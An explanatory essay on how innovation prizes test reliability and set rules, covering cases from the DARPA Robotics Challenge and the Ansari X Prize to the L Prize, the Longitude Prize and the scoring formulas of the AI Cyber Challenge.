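IHMC's experience suggests that removing the fear of falling can help more than slowing down. Its interface beeped when the robot's balance was off by about 2 cm and stopped the arms automatically at 4 cm. Operators no longer had to check every movement three times for collisions. The team told Atkeson and colleagues that when a fall was not fatal, because of the reset rule or because the robot could get up, its robot walked faster and fell less often, which the team attributed to a change in the operators' attitude. This is one team's impression, and its robot did fall twice on the first day. Still, it counts against the idea that working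 faster always makes a robot less reliable.

### Bugs that survived the rehearsals

Many failures had causes that existed before the timed runs began. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that led to falls or poor performance, and they had missed these bugs despite long testing in simulation and on real robots in replicas of the course. IHMC had tried hard to follow good software practice, yet one of its bugs contributed to a fall on the stairs on Friday.

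Small differences between the replicas and the real course caused trouble too. KAIST had problems because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the ground height by 4 cm and fell as it came off the rubble. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had been stable for a long time, perhaps because its robot was running on battery for the first time.

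The hardware was also fragile. WPI-CMU's Atlas typically ran for hours or at most days before something broke, and all three of these Atlas teams had to replace forearms during the finals. WPI-CMU and MIT had planned to pick up and turn the drill with two hands, which was better than using one if both arms were working. Atkeson and colleagues call this a huge mistake, because WPI-CMU's two arms rarely worked at the same time. They had hoped the forearms would be fixed in time, but they should have prepared a one-handed method.

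The fixed date of the finals may have hurt reliability more than the one-hour limit did. WPI-CMU switched to new electric forearms late and had little practice with them, and its members believed they could have tested better with more time. In *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)*, a set of slides, the event's organisers Pippine, Strauss and colleagues (2017) report that most teams that had stable hardware sooner did better. They also advise sponsors to settle the rules several months ahead, even if the rules are imperfect, because small changes can have unintended effects.

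Atkeson and colleagues think more preparation would not have caught every problem, and they doubt that further simulation would have made much difference. Some teams also avoided the most important tests. At the official rehearsal, DARPA did not allow the safety lines that catch a falling robot, so IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks for fear of wrecking their machines. WPI-CMU's robot climbed the stairs on both days of the finals, although it had never climbed a full set before. The team's safety line at home was too short, and nobody trusted the robot without one.

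## How much does a winning demonstration prove about reliability?

The organisers of the robotics contest thought that ten or more runs per team would have produced a more trustworthy ranking, but few prize sponsors can arrange that many. If a machine succeeds in all of n independent trials, a sponsor can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is above 0.05^(1/n). That lower bound is 5% after one success, 22% after two and 74% after ten. The bound after two successes is 22% because a machine that works 22% of the time will pass both trials about one time in twenty. Ruling out a success rate below 90% at the same confidence level takes 29 successes in a row.

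The formula leaves out engineers' test records and instrument readings, which makes it too pessimistic. It also assumes that the machine will later face the same conditions as in the trials, and in that respect it is too optimistic. It is still useful for roughly comparing four prizes with very different final tests.

| Prize | Top award | Final test | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari X Prize (2004) | $10 million | One craft, two flights within 14 days | The craft never flew again |
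| Lunar Lander Challenge, harder level (2009) | $1 million | One rocket, two flights within 135 minutes | The winning company flew test rockets until 2022, then went bankrupt |
| L Prize for a 60-watt replacement bulb (2011) | $10 million | 200 lamps lit for 7,000 hours, plus 1,300 in ordinary use | On sale in 2012, at a high price |
| XPRIZE Carbon Removal (2025) | $50 million | 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide removed in a year | Storage has to last for centuries |

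### Two flights in five days

The Ansari X Prize was a race to make two crewed flights to 100 km in the same craft within two weeks, with a limit on replaced parts. The craft had to have room for three adults, but the winning one never carried anyone except its pilot. According to daviddarling.info's *Ansari X prize*, the organisers first required three people on board and later let a single pilot fly with ballast in place of the passengers.

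That craft was SpaceShipOne, which aircraft designer Burt Rutan's company, Scaled Composites, built with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. On 21 June 2004 it cleared 100 km by little more than 100 metres. The team then flew for the prize on 29 September and 4 October. During the September climb, the craft began to roll without any command from the pilot, Mike Melvill, and turned about 29 times. Melvill shut the engine down early, stopped the rolling and still reached about 103 km. Brian Binnie flew the second flight, and IEEE Spectrum reported that it left a straight smoke trail.

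The flight with the rolls counted in full under the rules. The judges needed to know how high the craft went, whether the pilot came back safely and how much of the vehicle the team had replaced. Requiring a second flight ruled out a craft that could survive only one trip, and it took the team just five more days. But two successes are compatible with a success rate of 22%, and recording only pass or fail discards the most useful evidence from a flight that nearly went wrong.

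Allen retired SpaceShipOne after the second prize flight, when it had made six powered flights, three of them above 100 km. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) reports that Virgin Galactic, Richard Branson's space tourism company, ordered a fleet of larger craft under a $250 million contract. AVweb's *SpaceShipOne, Ansari X Prize Winner* reported at the time that Branson expected to be aboard a passenger flight within three years.

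Richard Branson had to wait almost 17 years, until July 2021, to fly to space with Virgin Galactic. In 2007 an explosion during a propulsion test killed three Scaled Composites workers. In NASA's 2013 report on its suborbital flight programme, Virgin Galactic's first flight to space was still a year away. In October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, the successor to SpaceShipOne, broke up in the air after the co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked its pivoting tail too early. Alsbury was killed. US accident investigators faulted Scaled Composites for not protecting the craft against a single human mistake of that kind.

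The pivoting tail was SpaceShipOne's most original feature, and it worked on every prize flight. A mistake that a pilot makes once in fifty flights would probably not show up in two flights, or even in six. Virgin Galactic flew its first paying customers in June 2023. Its craft, the commercial successor to SpaceShipOne, reached between 80 and 90 km and so never met the prize's altitude requirement.

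Two flights were enough for the sponsors' purposes, so it would be unfair to call the test a failure. Kay, who interviewed the managers of both space prizes and surveyed their entrants, says the sponsors wanted to show that private spaceflight was feasible and to change public opinion about it. He warns that winning entries may be experimental technology not ready for immediate use, and the sponsors of the prizes he studied did not directly adopt any of the winning machines. His suggested measures for evaluating a prize include performance records, media appearances and whether anyone commercialises the result, but not how often the winning machine works.

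A stricter test might also have left the sponsor with no winner. Of the 26 teams that entered, only three made any test flights and only one attempted to win. Kay reports that Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win $10 million. Requiring ten flights would have raised that cost and the risk to the pilots, with no extra reward.

Kay's related study in *R&D Management*, summarised by Challenge Works (2026), found that prizes were more likely to bring out new ideas when the rules were open-ended and the technology gap was large. Eighteen of the 26 Ansari teams came from outside the usual aerospace industry. Narrow specifications were better at speeding up work in fields that engineers already understood. With open-ended rules, however, a sponsor can't know in advance which parts of a design will be fragile, so it can hardly write a test for them.

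### One success in five windows

The Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge had narrower rules and a tournament format. NASA supplied the prize money and the X PRIZE Foundation ran the contest, in which small uncrewed rockets simulated a Moon landing. At the harder of two levels, a rocket had to take off vertically, fly for at least three minutes, land on another spot and then fly back, with no servicing in between except refuelling. Teams had two hours and 15 minutes for the whole attempt, and one landing had to be among artificial rocks and craters. If several teams succeeded, the one with the most accurate landings on average came first.

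Nobody won a prize in 2006 or 2007. Armadillo Aerospace, a Texas company founded by the video game programmer John Carmack, won the easier level in 2008. On 12 September 2009 it became the first to complete the harder level, with an average landing error of 34 inches (86 cm). If the prize had gone to the first team to finish, Armadillo would have collected $1 million and the contest would have ended.

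Masten Space Systems, a small company from Mojave, California, had a two-day slot at the end of October. According to Foust's *A wild finish for the Lunar Lander Challenge*, communications and plumbing problems kept its rocket, Xoie, on the ground in three successive flight windows. In the fourth, Xoie flew the first leg, but leaking alcohol caught fire just after landing. With the slot over, Masten asked for one more window the next morning, and the judges agreed after five hours of deliberation.

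The team worked through the night, with help from members of two rival teams, and put a dustbin under the leak to catch the alcohol. Xoie flew both legs on 30 October and landed with an average error of 7.5 inches (19 cm). Masten won the $1 million prize and Armadillo won $500,000.

Carmack thought the extra day was a mistake. He did not blame Masten for accepting it, and he conceded that the rules allowed the judges to grant it. He objected that Masten had already failed for two full days. In earlier years, he said, Armadillo would have won sooner if it could have gone back to its workshop overnight and tried again the next day.

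The judges' reason was a change of format. In earlier years teams had flown at a single annual event, where the judges could grant up to five windows. In 2009 teams flew at their own sites, with two visits of up to two days each, but the rule about extra windows remained, and Masten had used only four of its five. Will Pomerantz, who managed the contest for the X PRIZE Foundation, said the judges also considered the spirit of the competition and which outcome would do most for the industry. That last consideration is strange for a judge, because it concerns the effect of paying a team rather than the performance of its rocket.

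Kay recommends that sponsors not change the rules once a contest begins and that they make the winner obvious to the public. This contest more or less kept to its written rules, but the winner was far from obvious.

The extra window also weakened the evidence of reliability. A rocket that works one time in five has a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in two windows and a 67% chance in five. Masten succeeded in one of five, while Armadillo qualified with one window unused. On that limited record, Armadillo's rocket looked more dependable, but failed attempts did not affect the ranking.

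The tie-break instead measured landing accuracy, which Armadillo had chosen not to pursue. In a statement published by SpaceNews, Carmack wrote that he had never thought precise satellite positioning worth buying, because "it has no bearing on our commercial operations". He thought that Armadillo could probably have made a second flight during its own slot, and that the rocket would have landed within about 20 cm if a thruster problem had been fixed. Landing accuracy matters to a space agency, but a lander on the Moon could not have relied on positioning satellites in Earth orbit, so accuracy achieved that way would have been only loosely connected to the ability NASA wanted.

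Masten's later record is better evidence of reliability than its prize flight. The company used its rockets to test other organisations' equipment, including the autonomous landing systems pictured in NASA's *Xombie Space-Access Technology Demonstrator*. Masten had made more than 600 vertical flights by the time its rival Astrobotic bought it, according to Astrobotic (2022). Its rockets were evidently dependable, but the company had filed for bankruptcy the month before the sale, and Astrobotic paid $4.5 million for it.

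Armadillo moved on to a larger rocket that came down by parachute. In January 2013 the parachute failed to open and the rocket crashed. That August, Carmack told an audience in Dallas that the company was in "hibernation mode", as SpaceNews reported. The lander contest had not tested parachutes. Reliability is specific to a machine and the job it does, and neither company was still doing quite the job for which it had won.

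### Two hundred lamps in a hot room

A light bulb is much easier to test than a rocket because a sponsor can ask for many bulbs. The US Department of Energy launched its Bright Tomorrow Lighting Prize, or L Prize, in 2008, when most LED bulbs were poor. One category offered $10 million for an LED replacement for the ordinary 60-watt bulb. It had to produce more than 900 lumens of light and still give 70% of that output after 25,000 hours of typical household use. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Lumen Maintenance Testing of the Philips 60-Watt Replacement Lamp L Prize Entry* (2012) quotes the requirement from the law that set up the prize.

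A bulb takes almost 23 years to reach 25,000 hours if it burns for three hours a day, and nearly three years if it is never switched off, so the department tested for less time and extrapolated. Philips submitted 2,000 lamps in late 2009. The laboratory measured the light from 200 of them, then ran those 200 continuously in a chamber at 45°C and recorded their output every week. After 7,000 hours, or nearly ten months, a statistical model predicted that the lamps would still give 97.1% of their original light at 25,000 hours. The Department of Energy's *L Prize 60W Entry Field Assessments* describes more than 1,300 other lamps used at over 40 sites between June and October 2010, in different fittings, temperatures and patterns of use.

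Each part of the testing guarded against a different mistake. A manufacturer can hand-finish a couple of excellent lamps far more easily than 2,000. Constant burning in a hot room speeds up ageing but leaves out the switching on and off that happens in real buildings, which the field tests covered. The laboratory measured the lamps itself, so the sponsor did not have to trust Philips's own figures.

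Whether to test many lamps briefly or fewer lamps for longer depends on how lamps fail. The laboratory's 200 lamps had accumulated 1.4 million lamp-hours, an average of 7,000 each, when it made its prediction. Fifty-six lamps running for 25,000 hours would accumulate the same total. If lamps fail at random, at a constant rate, the two tests provide equally good evidence, and the first finishes two years sooner. If lamps wear out, the short test can miss the problem however many lamps it includes, because a component that dries up after 15,000 hours will look perfect at 7,000.

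The department kept all 200 lamps burning after it paid Philips in August 2011, instead of relying only on the model, and they reached 25,000 hours in April 2013. LightNow's *L Prize winner still going strong after 25000 hours* (2013) reported that none had failed and that on average they gave as much light as when they were new. The formula at the start of this section therefore puts the survival rate under those conditions above 98.5%. A smaller group of 31 lamps passed 60,000 hours in 2017, still with no failures and with 95.0% of their original light, according to the Department of Energy's *L Prize 60W Entry Lab Testing*.

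This is by far the best evidence of reliability from any of the four prizes. It took about 18 months of testing before the award, a purpose-built chamber and the help of dozens of organisations that hosted lamps. In a race, such a delay could hurt the first entrant, because a rival might finish while the first entrant's lamps were still being tested. A sponsor can avoid this by ranking the entries that pass by submission date. Entrants then have no reason to want a shorter test, although they still have a reason to submit early.

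Good test results didn't persuade many people to buy the bulb. It reached the shops in April 2012 at about $50, more than twice the department's first-year target of $22, and Philips later dropped it as cheaper LED bulbs took over. As with Whirlpool's prize-winning refrigerator, the product was good but its price put buyers off. The prize had set a minimum for durability but only a target for price, and few households will pay extra for a bulb that lasts for decades.

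The Department of Energy argues that the entry gave the industry a clear target and that prices fell as a result. A Philips executive credited the prize with advancing the company's LED research by three to five years. The sponsor and the winner both have reason to favor the prize, and LED prices were already falling, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, rivals could see from the published data how long a good LED bulb lasts, which they could not have learned from a manufacturer's claims on the packaging.

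### A thousand tonnes that nobody can weigh

The L Prize was easy to judge because light meters in different laboratories agree closely. Results in XPRIZE Carbon Removal were harder to measure. The contest opened in April 2021, with $100 million from Elon Musk's foundation, to reward ways of taking carbon dioxide out of the air or oceans and storing it durably. To win, a team had to remove at least 1,000 tonnes in the final year, after subtracting the emissions from its own operations. It also had to estimate its costs at a million tonnes a year and show how the method could eventually reach billions.

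XPRIZE announced the winners on 23 April 2025. Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on small farms in India and Africa, received the $50 million grand prize. NetZero, which turns crop waste into a form of charcoal, won $15 million. Vaulted Deep, which pumps organic waste underground, won $8 million, and UNDO, another crushed-rock company, won $5 million. Smaller awards during the competition made up the rest of the $100 million.

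These teams faced very different problems of proof. A company that pumps waste underground can weigh it and analyse its carbon content, and the main uncertainty is what would have happened to the waste otherwise. Crushed rock removes carbon through a chemical reaction spread over thousands of fields, and nobody can collect and weigh that carbon. Rainwater absorbs carbon dioxide and becomes slightly acidic, the acid dissolves the rock, and the carbon ends up as bicarbonate, which drains into rivers and eventually the sea, where it can stay for thousands of years.

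Companies usually estimate the amount by sampling the soil and measuring how much calcium and magnesium the added rock has lost. This loss is hard to detect because it is small compared with what the soil already contains. The top 20 cm of a hectare of soil weighs roughly 2,600 tonnes. If 1% of that is calcium, the field already holds 26 tonnes of it. Twenty tonnes of basalt might add 1.4 tonnes more, and if a quarter of the basalt dissolves in a year, the soil loses 0.35 tonnes. The company is looking for a change of about 1.3% in a field where one handful of soil may differ from the next by 10%. It would need nearly 500 samples before and another 500 after to distinguish the loss from chance. Companies reduce the number by also measuring elements such as titanium, which stay in the soil and show how much rock was there originally.

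Scientists disagree about how much confidence the results deserve. Supporters argue that careful sampling and cautious deductions give a usable figure. Sceptics reply that the loss of calcium shows only that rock has dissolved. Acid from nitrogen fertiliser can dissolve basalt without removing any carbon dioxide from the air. Crops and clay can hold on to the calcium for years, which delays the removal, and some of the carbon can escape back into the air on its way to the sea. Companies use models to account for these effects, but few long field trials have tested the models.

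An outside verifier can catch invented data, bad arithmetic and a forgotten lorry journey, but not an error shared by everyone who uses the method. Removing more tonnes doesn't correct a shared error either. Random errors shrink as samples accumulate, but if the method overstates removal by 30%, a team that reports 1,000 tonnes has removed about 770, and one that reports a million has removed about 770,000. Storage raises the same problem, because a one-year contest cannot observe what happens over centuries. The L Prize laboratory, by contrast, could test its prediction by keeping its lamps burning.

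A sponsor can allow for this by applying its minimum to the low end of the estimate. If the true amount might be as little as 70% of the measured one, a team would have to report about 1,430 tonnes to be credited with 1,000. This makes it harder to win with an uncertain method and gives entrants a reason to improve their measurements. It also favours methods that are easy to measure over methods that might remove far more carbon, which a sponsor looking for billions of tonnes may not want.

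## What do milestone payments, reduced awards and extended deadlines achieve?

The sponsors of the spaceflight, rocket, lamp and carbon prizes all paid awards, but when a deadline approaches and nobody has met the goal, a sponsor can keep the money, pay part of it for an incomplete result, or change the date or the goal. XPRIZE postponed the deadline of its Moon-landing contest several times, and the main prize still went unclaimed. XPRIZE also paid reduced awards for a medical device that fell short of the goal. The organisers of the Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance extended the deadline and relaxed the goal, then paid the full £8 million.

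### Ten years without a launch

XPRIZE announced the Google Lunar XPRIZE in 2007 with Google's money. It offered $20 million to the first team to land a private robotic craft on the Moon, travel 500 metres and send back high-definition video. According to Fortune (2017), second place was worth $5 million, and teams could earn bonuses for tasks such as finding water. Thirty-three teams signed up.

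XPRIZE extended the Google Lunar XPRIZE deadline at least three times, according to Air & Space's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One*. In early 2014 the deadline was 31 December 2015, and a year later SlashGear's *Google Lunar XPRIZE Awards $5.25m To Moon Mission Hopefuls* gave it as 2016. In January 2017, XPRIZE stopped requiring teams to finish their work on the surface by the end of that year and asked only that they launch by then. It later moved the deadline to 31 March 2018. In January 2018, XPRIZE announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch in time, and blamed fundraising, technical and regulatory difficulties.

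XPRIZE had also added partial awards along the way. *Google Lunar XPRIZE selects five teams to compete for US$6 million* (2014) explains that they recognised both technical achievements and the teams' financial hurdles. The judges chose 11 of 33 submissions, all from five teams, and evaluated tests for about a year. In January 2015, nine of the 11 won a total of $5.25 million. An imaging system earned $250,000, a working rover $500,000 and a landing system $1 million. According to AmericaSpace's *Moon Bound Google Lunar XPRIZE Awards $5.25 Million in Milestone Prizes* (2015), a team had to demonstrate all the hardware and software needed for a soft landing, including propulsion, sensors and landing legs, to win the landing award.

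| Former entrant | Milestone money | What happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Astrobotic (US) | $1.75 million | Launched in January 2024, never reached the Moon |
| Moon Express (US) | $1.25 million | Never launched |
| Team Indus (India) | $1 million | Never launched |
| Part-Time Scientists (Germany) | $750,000 | Filed for insolvency in 2019 |
| Hakuto, later ispace (Japan) | $500,000 | Crashed on the Moon in 2023 and 2025 |
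| SpaceIL (Israel) | None | Crashed on the Moon in 2019 |

SpaceIL launched eleven months after the final deadline. A sensor fault during the descent led to the main engine shutting down, but XPRIZE still gave the team $1 million. The first ispace lander crashed because its software rejected a correct altitude reading as the craft passed over a crater rim. The company had moved the landing site after settling the design, and its simulations had not covered the new terrain well enough. On ispace's second attempt, a laser rangefinder was too slow to measure the height. Astrobotic's lander leaked propellant within hours of launch because of a faulty valve, and the company put off its next lander until at least July 2026.

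Two American companies that had not entered the contest did land on the Moon. Intuitive Machines landed in February 2024, though its craft tipped over, and Firefly Aerospace landed in March 2025. NASA was paying both to deliver instruments, as it had paid Astrobotic.

The milestone awards probably did little to keep careful teams going. XPRIZE paid out just over $6 million in total, while the teams and their parent companies raised more than $300 million. A million-dollar award from expert judges may have impressed investors, but nobody has measured that effect. The awards also did not reliably predict which teams would land. Of the three winners of the landing award, only Astrobotic has launched a lander, and it failed before the descent, the stage the judges had assessed.

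Extending the deadline didn't produce a winner either, although XPRIZE said in 2018 that some teams were at last building flight-ready hardware. With one more year, SpaceIL's crash would have counted as an attempt, but even seven more years would not have produced a winner.

A firm deadline can push a team to fly before it is ready. Suppose a team has one lander, with a 10% chance of success if it flies now and 40% if it waits a year. If the deadline is certain to hold, the team should fly now. If it thinks the chance of an extension is above 25%, it should wait. This ignores rivals, who would make waiting less attractive. A sponsor known for extending deadlines therefore discourages rushed launches, but teams stop taking its dates seriously. In January 2018, SpaceNews reported that foundation officials had already ruled out any further extension.

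No team had met an earlier deadline, so the extensions didn't take the prize from anyone. They were hardest on teams that had quit or settled for a hasty design because they believed the earlier date. XPRIZE has not said how many of the 28 teams that left would have stayed if they had known the contest would run until 2018.

### Most of a tricorder

In 2012, XPRIZE launched the Tricorder contest, which offered $10 million for a portable device that could diagnose 13 medical conditions without a doctor and monitor five vital signs. The Qualcomm Foundation funded the prize. Of the 312 teams that joined, two reached the last stage, six months of consumer testing at the University of California San Diego.

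Neither device met every requirement. XPRIZE (2017) announced that the finalists had met a majority of the benchmarks for diagnostic accuracy and exceeded the requirements for user experience. Qualcomm (2017) was more generous, saying that the two teams' combined efforts exceeded the diagnostic benchmarks. Both statements can be true. If each device diagnosed a different set of eight conditions well enough, the pair might cover all 13, but a patient would need both. XPRIZE's announcement did not list the benchmarks that the teams missed, which matters because overlooking pneumonia is far more dangerous than overlooking an ear infection.

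XPRIZE paid $2.6 million to the leading team, Final Frontier Medical Devices, a small group led by an emergency doctor and his brother. The runner-up, Taiwan's Dynamical Biomarkers Group, received $1 million. Including $1 million in earlier milestone awards and $100,000 for a third team, Cloud DX, XPRIZE paid $4.7 million in total, less than half of the purse. The Qualcomm Foundation also committed $3.8 million to digital health, including consumer testing and further development of the devices, and had asked the university to propose a $2.5 million programme from that sum. The Roddenberry Foundation promised another $1.6 million to adapt the devices for hospitals and communities in poorer countries.

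It was sensible to give two promising prototypes a reduced award, since they had not met the goal, and to fund testing for what they still lacked. But this doesn't seem to have been enough to get either finalist's device on sale to ordinary consumers. The winning device, DxtER, was due to make its first appearance at an American scientific conference in July 2017, according to EE World. Cloud DX, which had won the least, went on to sell equipment for monitoring patients at home.

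The arrangement was less fair to people who had decided not to enter. An engineer who thought 13 accurate diagnoses were impossible might have entered if she had known that achieving most of them would earn $2.6 million. XPRIZE could have published a scale of awards at the start, as Parliament did in 1714 for three levels of accuracy.

### From 30 minutes to 60

When the Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance opened in November 2014, its *Prize Rules* (2014) required a test that gave a result in under 30 minutes, counting from the start of taking the sample, although the prize is usually described as being for a test that takes less than an hour. The test also had to be affordable. In India, where a week's course of a common antibiotic could cost as little as 100 rupees (about £1), a test that patients bought themselves should cost less than that.

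The rules set no minimum accuracy, because the level that doctors need varies between infections. After up to six months of independent testing, expert judges would decide whether a test was accurate enough to prevent harmful treatment decisions. They reviewed entries every four months, and a team that failed could submit an improved version eight months later. A team that entered too soon therefore lost some time, but it could still win if no rival won first.

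The organisers also set aside up to £2 million to support promising entries. Nesta, the British innovation foundation that ran the prize, gave small Discovery Awards to 29 teams in three rounds. In the second round, 13 organisations shared £250,000, about £19,000 each, and the four Indian teams in the third received between £10,000 and £25,000 each. In 2019 three Indian teams won larger grants of £100,000.

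Highfield, who sat on the committee that awarded the prize, writes in *Winner of £8m Longitude Prize will 'transform fight against superbugs'* that none of the seed funding went to the eventual winner. The winning team, from a laboratory at Uppsala University in Sweden, entered in 2015, founded the company Astrego in 2017 and later became part of the Japanese diagnostics firm Sysmex. Johan Elf, who led the laboratory, said that his group had been developing its measuring technology only for basic science, and that the prize criteria guided its work on the test. So the prize appears to have influenced the winner through its goal rather than its grants. The grants may still have helped other teams, and Challenge Works, the part of Nesta that delivered the prize, says several other tests are close to market.

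The rules set a closing date of 31 December 2019 but allowed the organisers to extend it. In late 2018 they extended it to at least the end of 2020 and left the criteria unchanged. Nesta's *Big news* explained that a diagnostic test usually takes five to seven years to develop. By that standard, a five-year contest was always too short for anyone starting from scratch. Nesta had also surveyed the teams, which cut the number on its register from 253 to 78.

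The Longitude Prize's last deadline was 30 September 2022. That April, the organisers announced that if no test met the 30-minute limit, they would reconsider the entries in the final round against a 60-minute limit. Longitude Prize's *60-minute diagnostic tests tackling antibiotic resistance to be eligible* (2022) explains that they did so because experts advised that a result within an hour would still help doctors choose the right drug. Laboratory results were taking two or three days.

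The winner was Sysmex Astrego's PA-100 AST System, a test for urinary tract infections. It draws a few drops of urine into tiny channels, some of which contain one of five antibiotics, and a microscope photographs the bacteria as they grow or fail to grow. It can detect an infection in 15 minutes and identify an effective antibiotic within 45.

The 30-minute limit was hard to meet because the test compares the growth of bacteria with and without a drug. Under good conditions, the bacterium behind most urinary infections divides about every 20 minutes. An untreated population can grow almost threefold in 30 minutes and almost fivefold in 45, so the extra time makes it easier to distinguish from one that a drug has stopped. In 2017 the Uppsala group published a laboratory method that, according to the paper's title, took less than 30 minutes, but the finished product was slower. With this kind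 of test, insisting on the original limit could well have meant accepting less reliable results.

The extra time probably improved the entries too. Astrego was two years old at the first closing date, so an award in 2019 would almost certainly have gone to someone else or to no one. The contest lasted another 20 months after the last entries arrived, partly because the judges had the tests tried where doctors would use them.

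Nesta had warned in the original rules that it might refine the criteria, and a 30-minute test kept first claim on the money until the end, which protected any team that had worked to the original limit. But a team that had given up because its test took 40 minutes had less than six months to come back, which is not long to revive a medical device. Any unfairness probably fell most heavily on people who had left years earlier.

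Challenge Works' advice is stricter than what it did here. Its 2026 guide tells organisers to set the judging criteria at the design stage "and stick to them", so that teams can decide rationally whether to compete. The guide gives the antibiotic prize's target as less than an hour, and a page for a newer Longitude Prize gives it as 45 minutes, the time the winner needed. Neither mentions the original 30 minutes, so a reader would not learn from them that the organisers had relaxed the goal.

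When it won in June 2024, the company had begun selling the test in Europe, was running studies in British doctors' surgeries and was seeking approval elsewhere, according to Challenge Works' *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024). The rules required only a finished prototype ready for clinical trials. The announcement did not give a price, so it is hard to tell whether the test meets the rules' standard of affordability, which used India as an example.

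The organisers also tried to make the test useful after the award. The winner had to spend the £8 million on developing and marketing its product, unless it could show that this was unnecessary. If it fails to exploit its patents and other rights within five years, the sponsors get a licence to do so.

### One prize or many?

The best evidence for a single large prize is the software contest that Graff Zivin and Lyons ran. According to Challenge Works' 2026 review of research, the benefit came almost entirely from teams, whose work was about 25% more novel when they competed for one prize. The novelty of individuals' work was similar either way. Average quality and the share of entrants who submitted something were also about the same under both rules. But designing software is cheap, so the experiment doesn't test how a company could pay its engineers for ten years while building a Moon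 lander.

Suppose a sponsor offers $20 million for a lunar mission with four steps (launch, orbit, landing and driving), each with a 60% chance of success if the previous one worked. The chance of completing all four is 13%, so the prize is worth $2.6 million on average to a team with no rivals. If the sponsor instead pays $5 million for each completed step, the average rises to $6.5 million, which might be enough for a team that could not otherwise justify entering. But a team that has landed then has only $5 million to gain from driving, instead of $20 million, and may decide to stop there. The sponsor also pays two and a half times as much on average, often for missions that fail partway.

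Staged awards make the most sense when nobody knows which approach will work. Challenge Works describes a study of 9,661 software contests, in which adding entrants lowered average performance but made an exceptional entry more likely. The increased chance of an exceptional entry was greater for problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, while the drop in average performance was greater for simpler problems. Small early grants can therefore be worthwhile if they keep varied approaches going, and a sponsor can concentrate the money on fewer teams once it knows more. In a theoretical paper included in the review, the economist Curtis Taylor recommends limiting entry from the start, because too many competitors duplicate each other's work.

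Winners usually keep their patents, so the prospect of sales can give competitors a reason to work on qualities that the rules leave out, as Galasso, Mitchell and Virag argue in *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (2018). That incentive is weak for a milestone on the way to a product, since an unfinished product is hard to sell.

The organisers of the Longitude Prize moved towards staged awards in their next contest, for technology that helps people with dementia live independently. The antibiotic prize had reserved £8 million of its £10 million for the winner. The dementia prize gave £3.42 million of its £4.42 million to teams along the way, first to 24 of them and then to five finalists, leaving £1 million for the winner. Researchers from the London School of Economics say they evaluated the finalists' devices independently of the organisers and the teams, and passed their findings to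 the judges.

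## How did the AI Cyber Challenge score speed against accuracy?

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used a scoring formula that took off points for both lateness and mistakes, so a team could work out how an extra hour of checking would affect its score. DARPA ran the contest from 2023 with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. Teams built AI systems that find flaws in software and repair them without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven.

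*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest's design and results, reports that the seven finalists' systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. They worked on 48 scored challenges built from 24 real open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most of the flaws were new and hand-made, so that an AI model could not just remember a published repair. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and up to $50,000 on commercial language models.

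DARPA announced the results in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million, and Theori, also a security company, won $1.5 million. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43.

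The AI Cyber Challenge was a tournament, since every system received the same challenges and the highest total score won. A team's repair did not lower the score of a rival that repaired the same flaw an hour later, so there was no pre-emption and teams raced only against the clock.

### What an hour of checking cost

DARPA set out the rules in its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). A correct repair earned up to 6 points. A proof that a flaw was real, in the form of an input that reliably crashed the program, earned up to 2. The organisers also sent out bug reports, some of them false, and a correct verdict on one earned up to 1 point. All these values shrank as the deadline approached. For a repair, the formula was:

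points = 6 × (0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × length of the window))

A repair earned 6 points if delivered immediately, 4.5 at half-time, and 3 at the last moment. Teams had 12 hours to examine a whole program and 6 hours to examine a recent change to one, so each hour of delay lowered a repair's score by a quarter of a point for a whole program and half a point for a change.

Suppose a repair has an 80% chance of being right at the start of a 12-hour window. Another hour of testing reduces its value by one twenty-fourth, so the testing is worthwhile if it raises that chance above about 83.5%. In a six-hour window, the threshold is about 87%. The penalty for an extra hour was modest and the same for every team, whereas under a race rule it would have depended on how close the nearest rival was.

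Most teams still hurried, and the average repair arrived about 24% of the way through its window. All seven systems submitted proofs as soon as they had them, because a second proof of the same flaw did not lower a team's accuracy.

### What a mistake cost

DARPA multiplied a team's total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. If a team makes nine accurate submissions and one inaccurate one, r is 0.9 and the multiplier is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, so the mistake lowers the score by 0.01%. The team loses about 6% of its score at 50% accuracy, 13% at 40%, and 41% at 20%. Because of the fourth power, the loss is negligible when mistakes are rare and grows quickly once they outnumber accurate submissions.

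This meant that an occasional wrong guess barely lowered a team's score. Suppose a system has found one flaw in a program and, at half-time, has submitted the proof, the repair and a correct statement that the two belong together. Those three accurate submissions are worth 9 points. The system could also submit a repair for something else that has only a 5% chance of being right but would earn 4.5 points if it were.

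| Speculative repairs, each with a 5% chance | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0 |
| One | 9.2 |
| Nine, each for a different suspected flaw | 8.3 |

A single wrong guess lowers this team's score by 0.035 points, so one guess would be worth making even with a 1% chance of success. Nine wrong guesses would take off almost a third of the team's 9 points. The first mistake barely changes the multiplier, but the fourth and fifth each take off about 0.4 points.

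But in this example, one more wrong repair can never lower the score by more than roughly 0.4 points. A guess is therefore worth submitting if it has better than about a one-in-twelve chance of being right, however many earlier guesses have failed. The multiplier deterred only guesses with a lower chance than that.

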